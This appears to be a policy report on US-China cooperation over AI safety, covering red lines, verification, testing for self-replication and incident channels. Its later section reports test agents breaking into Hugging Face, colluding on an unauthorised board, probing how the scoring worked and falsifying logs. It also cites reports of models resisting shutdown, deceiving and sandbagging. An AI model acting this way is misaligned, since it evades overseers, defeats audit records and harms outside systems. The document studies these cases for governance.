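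Co-authorship is a better guide to contact within the field. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers in the United States and China work together more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common country for American researchers' foreign co-authors, and it was still ahead in the latest complete data.

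This is less impressive than it sounds because most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author, so China leads only among the minority that do. Bucknall and colleagues also left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their series ends in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. It predates the rapid growth of interest in AI safety and most of the measures of the past two years, so it can't show whether the collaboration survived those measures.

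Yaqi Li's essay in China Focus argues that cooperation in research on governing AI grew stronger after Trump returned to office. Li's evidence is mainly the dialogues, the glossary and meetings such as one in March 2026, when the US-based Safe AI Forum compared the two countries' rules for frontier AI with scholars at Fudan University. This shows that a few dozen well-connected people still meet, but it is little evidence about the thousands of younger researchers who might replace them. Li also credits networks that formed at places such as Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, where Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, was once an affiliate. Fewer such networks will form if fewer students go abroad.

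Companies also brought Chinese and American researchers into contact. Microsoft set up a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. The laboratory also helped China's technology industry grow, and its first head later founded a Chinese AI company. The team published its design and American companies benefited as well, though an American official worried about leaks could use this history as a warning.

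During the Cold War, visits between scientists were rare enough that officials knew about them in advance and wanted reports afterwards, like those Topchiev wrote. Today, a Chinese student who writes a paper with an American professor reports to nobody in particular, and neither government learns much from it. Officials are therefore more likely to notice the contact when they suspect a leak.

### The case for limits

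There are good reasons for some limits on AI safety research. Methods that make a model safer often make it more useful too. For example, training a model on people's judgements of its answers reduces harmful behaviour and also makes the model much better at following instructions. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) calls the spread of such knowledge "proliferation". It also warns of "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which participants reveal how advanced their country's AI is. A participant might do this deliberately to win trust, or accidentally by explaining which problems their colleagues are working on.

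If an American at a dialogue mentions that his company's model still fails to notice a certain kind of network intrusion, a hostile intelligence service learns which kind of attack to try, even though he has revealed nothing about how to build the model. A rival that learns the other side is weaker than it had assumed may also take more risks.

Bucknall and colleagues add that joint work can let a partner do damage, such as by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides will use. Universities already check partners against sanctions lists and the American list of controlled goods. These checks cover who the partner is and the general type of technology, but offer little help in deciding whether a particular piece of safety research is risky.

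The Corson panel's reassurance also applies less well to China than it did to the Soviet Union. Chinese students are far more numerous than Soviet visitors were, and China's best models are close to the American ones, whereas the Soviet Union was far behind in computing. Much of what makes a frontier laboratory good is unpublished practical know-how, which a researcher can take home in her head.

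### What can be discussed safely

But the main current limits apply to safety work as they do to any other work. A proclamation about a student's old university, or an order about a user's nationality, affects someone trying to contain a cyberweapon as much as someone improving one. Such limits also miss some of the ways technology leaks. AFP reports that each country has recently accused the other of stealing the capabilities of its AI models. One known method, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, can be done over the internet without a visa.

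Guest and Williams try to deal with the problem through the agenda. They list subjects that experts from both countries could discuss with little risk:

- lessons from putting safety practices into effect, such as assessing a model's risks before release or hiring outsiders to attack it;
- each country's experience of regulating AI, and which risks need an international answer;
- red lines, and ways to stop dangerous models from spreading to other countries or groups;
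- how an AI accident or an act of misuse could turn into a catastrophe;
- safety methods that add little to a model's abilities, such as detecting abnormal behaviour, keeping a model from seeking power, or making several AI systems safe when they interact;
- tests for whether a model could escape human oversight.

Some of these discussions could even reduce leaks, because companies could compare ways to protect against espionage. But an agenda can't stop a participant from saying too much. Guest and Williams also don't cover espionage against attendees or try to settle how much risk a useful conversation is worth. They are unsure whether knowing more about a rival makes a race more dangerous, because the formal models give conflicting results. The results of one suggest that it does so only when a small lead gives a large chance of winning.

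Bucknall and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about joint research. They think rivals can cooperate most easily on common protocols, such as a shared definition of an AI incident, and on methods of verification. They consider shared infrastructure and model evaluations harder, which weakens the case for the safety institutes to start by testing models with China. The group includes Bengio and staff of the Safe AI Forum, so it probably began with some sympathy for cooperation, but it does name the risks in the areas it recommends.

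Verification is safer than evaluation, on their account, because evaluating a model may reveal something new about it, while verifying a claim only checks what the model's owner has already said. For example, asking what data a company used to train a model could expose its secrets, but checking its statement that it used a particular set of data need not reveal anything else. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let its members fly over one another's territory, but only with approved sensors whose resolution the treaty fixed in advance.

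Researchers from the two countries could develop such methods in the open and pay outsiders to look for hidden backdoors, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest. This work would count as fundamental research under the 1985 directive, and its early stages would not need a restricted model. Measuring how much computing power a rival has used is harder, because it may require close knowledge of the chips. The people who know the chips best work for the companies that make them, and some executives at those companies in China now need permission to take their children on holiday abroad.

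## Proposals that could be used after an AI shock

Researchers developing ways to verify an AI agreement need to know what it would require. After a shock, officials will have little time to write an agreement, so they will depend heavily on what the expert networks have already drafted. The scientists' dialogues have issued five statements since 2023, and other groups have written topic lists, notification schemes and a plan for a pause in training. None of these is ready to use as a proposal, though some are much closer than others.

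### What the scientists have asked for

At Ditchley in October 2023, the scientists asked governments to register powerful models, monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. They wanted outside auditors to examine how developers protect and test their models. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, they also recommended red lines that, if crossed, would trigger the immediate shutdown of the AI system and all its copies. They had not yet decided where the lines should be.

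Five months later in Beijing they named five, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- No AI system should have the ability to replicate or upgrade itself unless humans explicitly approve and help.
- None should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
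- None should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- None should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other lines, or how likely it is to do so.

Testers could look for breaches of most of these lines before release, because they restrict what a system can do. The line on power restricts what a system does, so only monitoring can detect a breach. Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are open to interpretation. If a model saves a trained chemist two days in the library, its developer would call the help insubstantial, but a rival government might disagree.

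The scientists also proposed ways to enforce the red lines. Countries would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers would have to prove that their models could not cross the lines. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. This penalty is strong, but it requires an auditor that both Washington and Beijing accept.

The Venice meeting in September 2024 was meant to work out how to enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for three things. The first was emergency preparedness agreements, in which national safety authorities would agree on incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires" that trigger a response. The second was a safety assurance framework. A model that passed an early warning threshold would need a "safety case", a detailed argument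 that its design is safe, like those engineers prepare in other dangerous industries. States could require independent experts to approve the case before the developer continued training the model. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. The third was research on verification, so that one state could eventually check another's claims.

The proposal gives a regulator a usable structure, but it leaves the thresholds blank and exists in two versions. In the text Gardels printed, the safety case has to show a low probability of harm, and research funds should eventually reach a third of AI research and development. In the other version, the safety case needs a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, and the funding target is only a "significant fraction". An official who needed to use the proposal quickly would first have to find out which version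 the scientists supported.

In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some AI systems had already shown the ability and inclination to undermine their creators' control. They called for safety assurance from developers, research on systems that are safe by design, and "Global Verifiable Red Lines" with an international body to coordinate standards, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. They had named the red lines sixteen months earlier and were still asking for a verifiable version. A broader petition, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, also calls for "clear and verifiable" lines. Its supporters gave governments until the end of 2026 but did not specify which lines they wanted, according to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*.

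The London statement of April 2026 is narrower and more practical. The scientists asked governments and developers to jointly set thresholds for cyberattack abilities. Models above those thresholds would undergo testing and a delayed release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The full text, published by Tsinghua AIR, also includes early access for trusted defenders, so they can repair software before attackers get the model, and identity checks for users of the most dangerous models. For open-weight models, developers would filter dangerous biology out of the training data. Existing agencies could start on much of this, but the statement also left the thresholds to be set later.

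### A red line as a treaty clause

Of the five Beijing red lines, the one on self-replication seems the easiest to turn into law. The World Economic Forum (2025) also gives unauthorised self-replication as an example of a red line. Negotiators would still need a definition, a test, a threshold, a rule about who reports, and a way for each country to check the other's compliance.

The Beijing definition is too broad for a treaty. Taken literally, it forbids any system that could copy itself without human help, even if a human approved the copy. For example, it could forbid an AI agent that starts ten more copies of itself on an engineer's instruction, because the agent may need no help to do so. The definition also covers building new AI systems of similar or greater ability, which would include AI research done partly by AI. A treaty clause would work better if it covered only copies that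 run on computers outside the developer's control and left self-improvement for separate talks.

Open-weight models are a further difficulty. An agent built on one can download its own weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up the model, from a public website. An agent built on a closed model would first have to steal the weights from its developer. Chinese negotiators would notice that the same definition therefore covers many Chinese models and few American ones.

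The most useful existing test is the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework for frontier risks. It sets red lines and early warning indicators for several dangers, including self-replication, and the laboratory has evaluated 18 leading models against them, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Concordia AI helped write the framework, so it is not an independent judge of its quality, but Americans can at least examine the procedure of a state-backed Chinese laboratory.

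The red line leaves open how to run any such test. Testers can put an agent in a sealed network with a second computer and see whether it can start a working copy there. Giving the agent its own weights skips the hardest step for a closed model, which is getting them, but withholding them means also testing the company's security. Testers also have to choose between telling the agent to copy itself, which measures ability, and giving it some other task to see whether it tries, which measures inclination. The Beijing wording is about ability, but an accident would probably also require some inclination or a person who gave the order.

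The threshold then has to be a number. Suppose the two countries agree that no tested model may copy itself even once. Sixty independent trials without a copy would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the model succeeds less than about 5 per cent of the time. Showing a rate below 1 per cent would take about 300 such trials. A model that succeeded 1 per cent of the time would still make about 100 copies given 10,000 similar opportunities in ordinary use. These calculations also assume that the model doesn't recognise the test and behave better than usual.

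Under the scientists' reporting proposal, developers would bear the burden of proof and answer to their national authorities. China's Cyberspace Administration can already require tests, but American companies cooperate with government testers voluntarily, so Washington might need a new law before it could promise mandatory testing. The two countries' authorities would then have to inform each other. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests starting with designated emergency contact points between the relevant agencies.

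With all these choices made, a clause might read as follows. The numbers are only illustrations:

> The developer runs 300 trials of the agreed test before releasing any model trained with more than the agreed amount of computing power. The developer may not release the model if it starts a copy of itself on an outside computer without the recorded approval of a named employee. The developer reports any such copy to its national authority within 24 hours. The authority informs its counterpart within a further 24 hours and, on request, repeats the test in front of two of the counterpart's observers.

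The clause requires a record of approval because neither government would trust the other to judge intent. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to support cyber theft "with the intent of" giving their companies a commercial advantage. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, says that agreement was short-lived and unenforceable for the same reason.

| What a negotiator needs | What exists | What is missing |
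|---|---|---|
| Definition | The Beijing wording | A narrower text that also deals fairly with open-weight models |
| Test | The Shanghai laboratory's evaluation of 18 models | A version that both governments accept and models don't recognise |
| Threshold | The idea of early warning levels, from Venice | Any agreed number |
| Reporting | A burden of proof on developers, and proposed contact points | An American legal duty and a deadline |
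| Checking | A list of possible methods | A method that both sides have tried on a real model |
| Response | Shutdown of the system and all copies, from Ditchley | Someone with authority over a copy running in a third country |

Verification is the weakest part of these proposals. The Venice scientists listed independent audits, software that logs what happened, and mechanisms built into AI chips, but only as subjects for research. Observers at a repeated test would also learn what else the model can do. Access would be unequal too. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that American officials can already test China's open-weight models, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander think such access should not be on the agenda.

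By the end of 1962, test ban negotiations were much further along than work on an AI copying clause is now. Everyone agreed on what a nuclear explosion was, experts from both sides thought monitoring was feasible, and Kennedy and Khrushchev were arguing mainly about how many inspections and unmanned seismic stations to allow. The corresponding numbers for an AI copying clause have not been set.

The two governments could also fall back on a partial ban that needed no inspectors. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a rule covering only released models, which outsiders can examine more easily. It would leave out unreleased models, as the partial test ban left out underground tests. Such a rule would miss much of the danger, because laboratories first encounter new risks in models they have not released. It would also fall mainly on China, because Chinese laboratories, unlike American ones,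 publish the weights of most of their best models.

### Contact points and common terms

Xiao Qian, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, proposes organising the official dialogue around the three risk categories in the International AI Safety Report, rather than starting with fixed limits on models. On misuse, the two governments could identify kinds of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. On malfunctions, a joint technical group could compare ways of testing models and reporting incidents. On systemic risks, she suggests subjects such as protecting children and the effects on jobs, which may be the least politically sensitive.

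Xiao's most urgent proposal is for contact points through which the two countries could notify each other of serious AI accidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, AI-enabled cyber events and newly found vulnerabilities. A faulty warning or an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network by mistake could look like an attack, and a distrustful government might have little time to find out what happened. The contact points could later develop into a fuller crisis mechanism. The two governments took up the idea of an incident channel later that September.

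Notification needs far less verification than a red line, since a government can pass on a warning without opening a laboratory to inspectors. It still needs a threshold, because frontier models often behave unexpectedly and an agency that reported every case would soon be ignored. Negotiators could distinguish between an agent that misbehaves inside a test, one that reaches outside computers, and one that reaches computers in the other country, with a shorter reporting deadline at each step. The experts have not yet agreed on such levels.

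A contact point also works only if somebody answers. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but Kimmel recalls that the Chinese military did not connect the call.

The two sides would also need common terms. In July 2026 Xi Jinping made his first known reference to the risk of losing control of AI, according to DigiChina. But an essay in the party's main theoretical journal the day before used "human control" more broadly, to include preserving people's judgement and power. American delegates could think they had agreed on how to stop a runaway model when the Chinese delegates had agreed to something closer to a social principle. Kimmel also warns that "secure and controllable" can mean protecting Chinese technology from foreigners.

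China's technical bodies are more specific. The standards committee TC260 wrote in the second version of its risk framework, from September 2025, that AI had shown a trend towards "recursive self-improvement", and it listed disobedience and deception among the risks of models. According to MIRI, the framework also covered reports of models that resisted shutdown, broke out of containment or deliberately did badly in tests. These passages are close to the Beijing red lines, so a negotiator could start from Chinese wording that already has some official standing.

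The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China's main AI conference released in July 2025, proposes shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, and a framework for sharing information about threats. Concordia AI points out that the conference, not the central government, issued the plan, and that no public body is responsible for carrying it out.

### The Oxford topic list

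Another approach is to look for subjects on which U.S. and Chinese documents already agree. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), researchers linked to Oxford, collected 44 texts in April 2024, including laws, official guidelines and company papers. They read the texts in the original languages, sorted passages by risk and by method of governance, and graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak. The overlap was at least moderate for every major risk except privacy. It was strong, for example, on telling users enough about how an AI system works.

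They then set aside subjects tied too closely to existing tensions, and matched the rest to different channels:

- Governments would discuss how to evaluate models for dangerous abilities and how to keep these from terrorists and other non-state actors.
- Governments and companies would work on technical standards for reliability and for testing models against deliberate attack.
- Industry groups would hold discussions with Chinese companies, particularly on showing where content came from.
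- Track II groups would take up newer approaches to safety that officials have not yet adopted.

The list is useful for setting an agenda but contains no terms that anyone could sign. Two documents can also use similar words, such as "control", with different aims. The documents date from before the Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI, one of the main American sources. The team read about twice as many Chinese texts as American ones and relied on discussion instead of formally measuring whether its readers graded passages alike. A review of newer documents would probably find less overlap between the two countries on the word "safety" and perhaps more on cyberattacks.

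### A pause in training

The most complete plan for limiting AI comes from outside the dialogues. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Semafor, the group wants the United States and China to pause frontier research temporarily while developers work out how to proceed safely. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Thomas Larsen, a member of the group, wants the development of superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The plan includes declarations of computing power and a pause in training by 2029.

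Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes an arms control deal under which both countries would regulate frontier AI together, so that neither had to fear the other cutting corners. A pause is easier to define than most red lines because large training runs need many chips, which are physical objects. But each government would have to trust that the other had declared all of them. The Venice scientists treated checking declared training runs as something future methods might allow.

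Kimmel thinks Beijing could see such a plan as a covert way to contain China, and expects it to be reluctant to offer the openness that arms control requires. Kimmel compares this with China's approach to nuclear weapons, where it appears to be building towards parity instead of negotiating while behind. Soviet leaders also signed limits on missiles and missile defence only as their force was catching up with the American one. If the comparison holds, a pause would become easier to negotiate as the gap between Chinese and American models closed.

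Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander reject the arms control approach, at least for now. They want American and Chinese officials and technical experts to meet regularly and exchange testing methods and safeguards. Neither side would make its precautions depend on the other's. The two countries could agree on red lines later, once they had regained some trust. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, which each country endorsed for its own reasons and not in exchange for a concession.

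This approach avoids the problem of verification, since nobody promises anything that needs checking. It would work for precautions that a country wants to take anyway, such as keeping terrorists away from a dangerous model. It would do much less for precautions that require a country to give up its lead, because a government that slows down alone has no assurance that its rival will follow. Leaders might want those precautions most after a shock.

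### What former officials think feasible

Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people involved in Track II dialogues on AI safety to rate twelve possible topics for an official dialogue. The former officials had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. Each person rated the topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress, and for value in reducing serious risks. Kimmel took some of the topics from the Oxford list and others from news of the planned dialogue.

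Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. They disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials rated only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility, namely nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II participants were more optimistic about almost every topic and considered the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four subjects came out ahead:

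- the risk that current or near-future models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- dangers specific to non-state actors;
- renewed talks on nuclear risk.

The sample is far too small to settle the order. If one of the seven former officials had changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would have moved by almost 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Kimmel also found the participants through professional connections and, for the Track II group, referrals, so neither group is a representative sample of its profession. All seven former officials were American, so they could only estimate what Beijing would accept. The Track II participants have reasons to believe in dialogues they have spent years working on.

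The gap between the groups is more believable than the exact ranking, because each group had experience the other lacked. The former officials had seen China suspend talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and other crises. The AI experts had seen Chinese colleagues agree with them about technical dangers, which is a poor guide to what happens when an unrelated dispute interrupts the talks. The AI experts' advice on what to discuss is probably better than their estimate of how long the talks will last.

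The survey's leading subjects, the London statement, the Oxford list and Xiao's first category all include the misuse of AI by terrorists or criminals, which the two governments have similar interests in preventing. Loss of control is missing from Kimmel's top four, although the Beijing and Shanghai statements were largely about it. If the next shock is an AI system that escapes its developer, the subjects officials have prepared best may therefore not address it.

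To guard against biological weapons, the London scientists want governments to make screening of synthetic DNA orders comprehensive and compulsory, building on existing national rules. Officials could take up this proposal fairly quickly. Companies that make DNA for laboratories can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who is buying. Each country could enforce screening on its own companies without showing anyone an AI model, and could test the other country's companies by placing harmless orders designed to be flagged. Negotiators would still need to agree on a common list of sequences, how close a match has to be, and permission for the test orders.

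## The incidents of 2026 and the official US–China dialogue

Two AI events in 2026 gave officials in Washington and Beijing a reason to look for proposals like these. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos model showed a new level of skill at cyberattacks, and in July AI agents built by OpenAI broke into another company's systems. The two governments agreed in May to restart official talks on AI, and in September to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. These events offer the first chance to see whether the expert networks' ideas reach leaders after a shock, but only a partial test, because the governments have published little about the talks and the channel was still not working in mid-November.

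### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyberattack skills broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, an American research group that measures AI abilities, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, citing Reuters, reported that they also falsified logs to hide their activity.

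Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The company has since acknowledged that its agents hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

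The red line on cyberattacks in the scientists' Beijing statement covers roughly this kind of event. But an official reading the statement in July could not have told whether the agents had crossed it, because the statement doesn't specify how large a loss counts or who decides. The falsified logs also weaken one of the checks that the Venice scientists wanted researchers to develop, software that records what happened, because such a record is useful only if the agent cannot alter it.

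### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments had first held official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Cyberspace Administration writes most of China's binding AI rules.

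*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) explains that the American delegation brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese delegation consisted of foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about chip restrictions. They issued no joint statement and agreed on no joint projects. Both sides said they wanted to continue, but the American government showed little interest after Trump returned to office.

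Mythos changed that. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May, and on 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said they had agreed to launch a dialogue between the governments. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He said this was needed because of the jump in ability with Mythos and the similar jumps he expected from OpenAI and Google. The July break-in came after the agreement, so it can't have started the dialogue, although it may have affected what the two sides chose to discuss.

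Trump was less sure. He told Fox News that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing", but then said he wanted some guardrails.

### Trade negotiators take over

On 20 September, Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks and also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported that China's Commerce Ministry afterwards called this the first dialogue on AI, led by He and Bessent, and described it as part of the two countries' trade consultations. The ministry was presumably counting only dialogues since the May agreement, because officials had already met in Geneva.

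Xi then made a state visit to Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a White House fact sheet, released late on 25 September, that announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits", which would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. According to the White House, the two sides had also agreed to use the administration's term, "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry described the same results but continued to call it AI. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

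Putting the treasury secretary in charge gave the dialogue access that no Track II group could match, because Bessent and He Lifeng answer to the two presidents and were already meeting regularly. He Lifeng also has close ties to the planning agency, which reportedly oversees the China AI Safety and Development Association, so a finding by Chinese testers could reach him through officials he knows. The American testers at CAISI have a less direct route to Bessent because they work for the Commerce Department.

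The change also moved the talks away from the officials whom the experts knew best. Fu Ying comes from the Foreign Ministry, which led the Chinese side in 2024. Kahl, Hass and Shanahan worked at the Pentagon or in the White House. Track II participants might have found it easier to brief the Geneva delegations than to brief two teams of trade negotiators. If Geneva failed because technical experts sat opposite diplomats, the New York session avoided that mismatch but had less technical expertise. Reports of the session name Bessent, He and Greer but no technical staff.

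The Treasury's lead also ties AI safety to trade. When the same two people handle tariffs and AI incidents, either can delay one to gain something on the other. Singer warns against one such bargain, in which Washington would loosen chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. In November, Washington instead tightened its technology protections. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners announced a supply-chain pact and promised to work together against the theft of "sensitive technology", a term that covers "knowledge" as well as goods and software, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The next day the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Washington was meanwhile preparing to exchange testing practices with Beijing, some of which are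 also a form of knowledge.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent spoke on 10 November to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the nonprofit that runs the Track II dialogue on the digital economy. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", and to create a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. He added that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

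Days before the leaders met, several people familiar with the discussions said the channel was not yet operating but did not explain the delay. Senior officials were instead contacting each other directly, according to Daily Sabah's *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push*.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said safeguards, at least minimal ones, were a good thing. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's Czech-language report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

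The main result came out afterwards, when Bessent said in another CNBC interview that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, 2026). VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement.

Without a text, the two halves of Bessent's account are hard to reconcile. If an air-defence battery shot down one drone without its crew's involvement, it would break the understanding according to the first half, because no human took part in a military decision. It might not according to the second, since shooting down one drone is hardly a major military action. Xi's reported words concern human control in general and do not mention military decisions, so a Chinese official could sincerely describe the understanding in a third way. The 2024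 statement on nuclear weapons covered much less, but the White House put it in writing.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders under pressure could rely on a machine's recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions belong to humans. He thinks there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Schneider's war games for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue were built around accidents of this kind, so some of these scenarios may already exist in private.

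It is unclear whether the dialogue met again in November; the session may have taken place quietly or been postponed. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for the 27th and were preparing it within the trade consultations. On 24 November Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the next session as due that month. Officials had been discussing the agenda and participants, but the participant list is not public. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting of the year.

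### Where the ideas came from

The companies' effect is the easiest to document, since Bessent named Mythos on television when he explained why the two countries were going to talk. He did not need a dialogue between American and Chinese scientists to learn about it. He also called the leading American companies "very good partners", so he had his own sources on what their models could do.

The Venice scientists asked for agreements on incident reporting in 2024, and Xiao Qian proposed contact points for AI accidents shortly before the September summit. Her proposal is the closest to the incident channel the presidents announced, but the timing alone does not show that either negotiator was following her. The two governments also had an obvious model in the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and the press was soon calling the new channel a "red telephone". Edelman's argument that officials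 lack the time for long studies does not help much here, because nobody needs a long study to think of a hotline. Officials did need one to define an incident, and that definition was missing.

The exchange of testing practices is a more interesting case, because it seems to have entered the plan late. In May Bessent wanted best practices for keeping models away from non-state actors. By November he was also promising to exchange best practices for testing them. Three earlier events could explain the addition:

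- Participants in the National Committee's own dialogue had asked in October 2025 for testing methods that give comparable results in both countries. Bessent announced the exchange in a speech to the same committee.
- Singer, the day before the May summit, had urged the two governments to begin with testing for extreme risks. He suggested comparing how to organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness.
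- Trump's order of June had set up American testing of powerful models before release, so by November Bessent may simply have been offering to discuss what his own government was doing.

The third explanation is probably the safest because it doesn't assume that experts had any influence. The first offers the best chance of finding a Track II contribution, since the host of the speech had the idea in writing and Bessent's staff must have dealt with the host. The committee's records might show whether they discussed the idea.

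Experts may also have helped by making the subject less one-sided. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. American officials who doubted in 2024 that anyone in China took these risks seriously had better evidence two years later that some people there did. The evidence came from published technical work and did not depend on a private meeting.

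The understanding on military decisions most likely came through officials. Before Shenzhen, Chinese, Russian and American working groups discussed AI in nuclear command systems and a possible joint statement against nuclear war, according to the Azerbaijani site Zerkalo, citing the *South China Morning Post*. One of the newspaper's sources thought Beijing saw progress on nuclear questions as a way to steady relations with Washington. Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, did issue a joint statement. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) lists nuclear risk reduction among the statement's subjects, but not AI. Officials already had the 2024 wording to build on, and anything the Track II groups contributed to it would have reached Shenzhen that way.

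### Who would answer the call

An incident channel has to work for events like the one in July. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. He said both governments would first need to require companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He also thought the channel would need its own technical staff. California's SB 53 already requires companies to report certain incidents, but the national government will run the channel.

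A rule that gave the responsible country 24 hours from the event to send a warning would have failed in July, because OpenAI did not find out that its agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended. If the target had been a Chinese ministry that noticed the intrusion on 16 July, traced it to computers in the United States and called Washington, the only honest answer for four days would have been that nobody knew who was responsible. The channel would therefore have to carry questions as well as warnings, and each government would need a way to question its companies quickly and be believed when it reported that they had found nothing yet. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate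 attack was not under way.

How serious an incident must be to warrant using the channel is also undecided. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in might not have met that standard, although it most clearly shows why a channel would be useful. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks both leaders should quickly be told of any incident affecting nuclear command systems. Triolo adds that the channel will last only if each side can protect sensitive information. A full account of how an agent escaped would also reveal a weakness in the company's defences.

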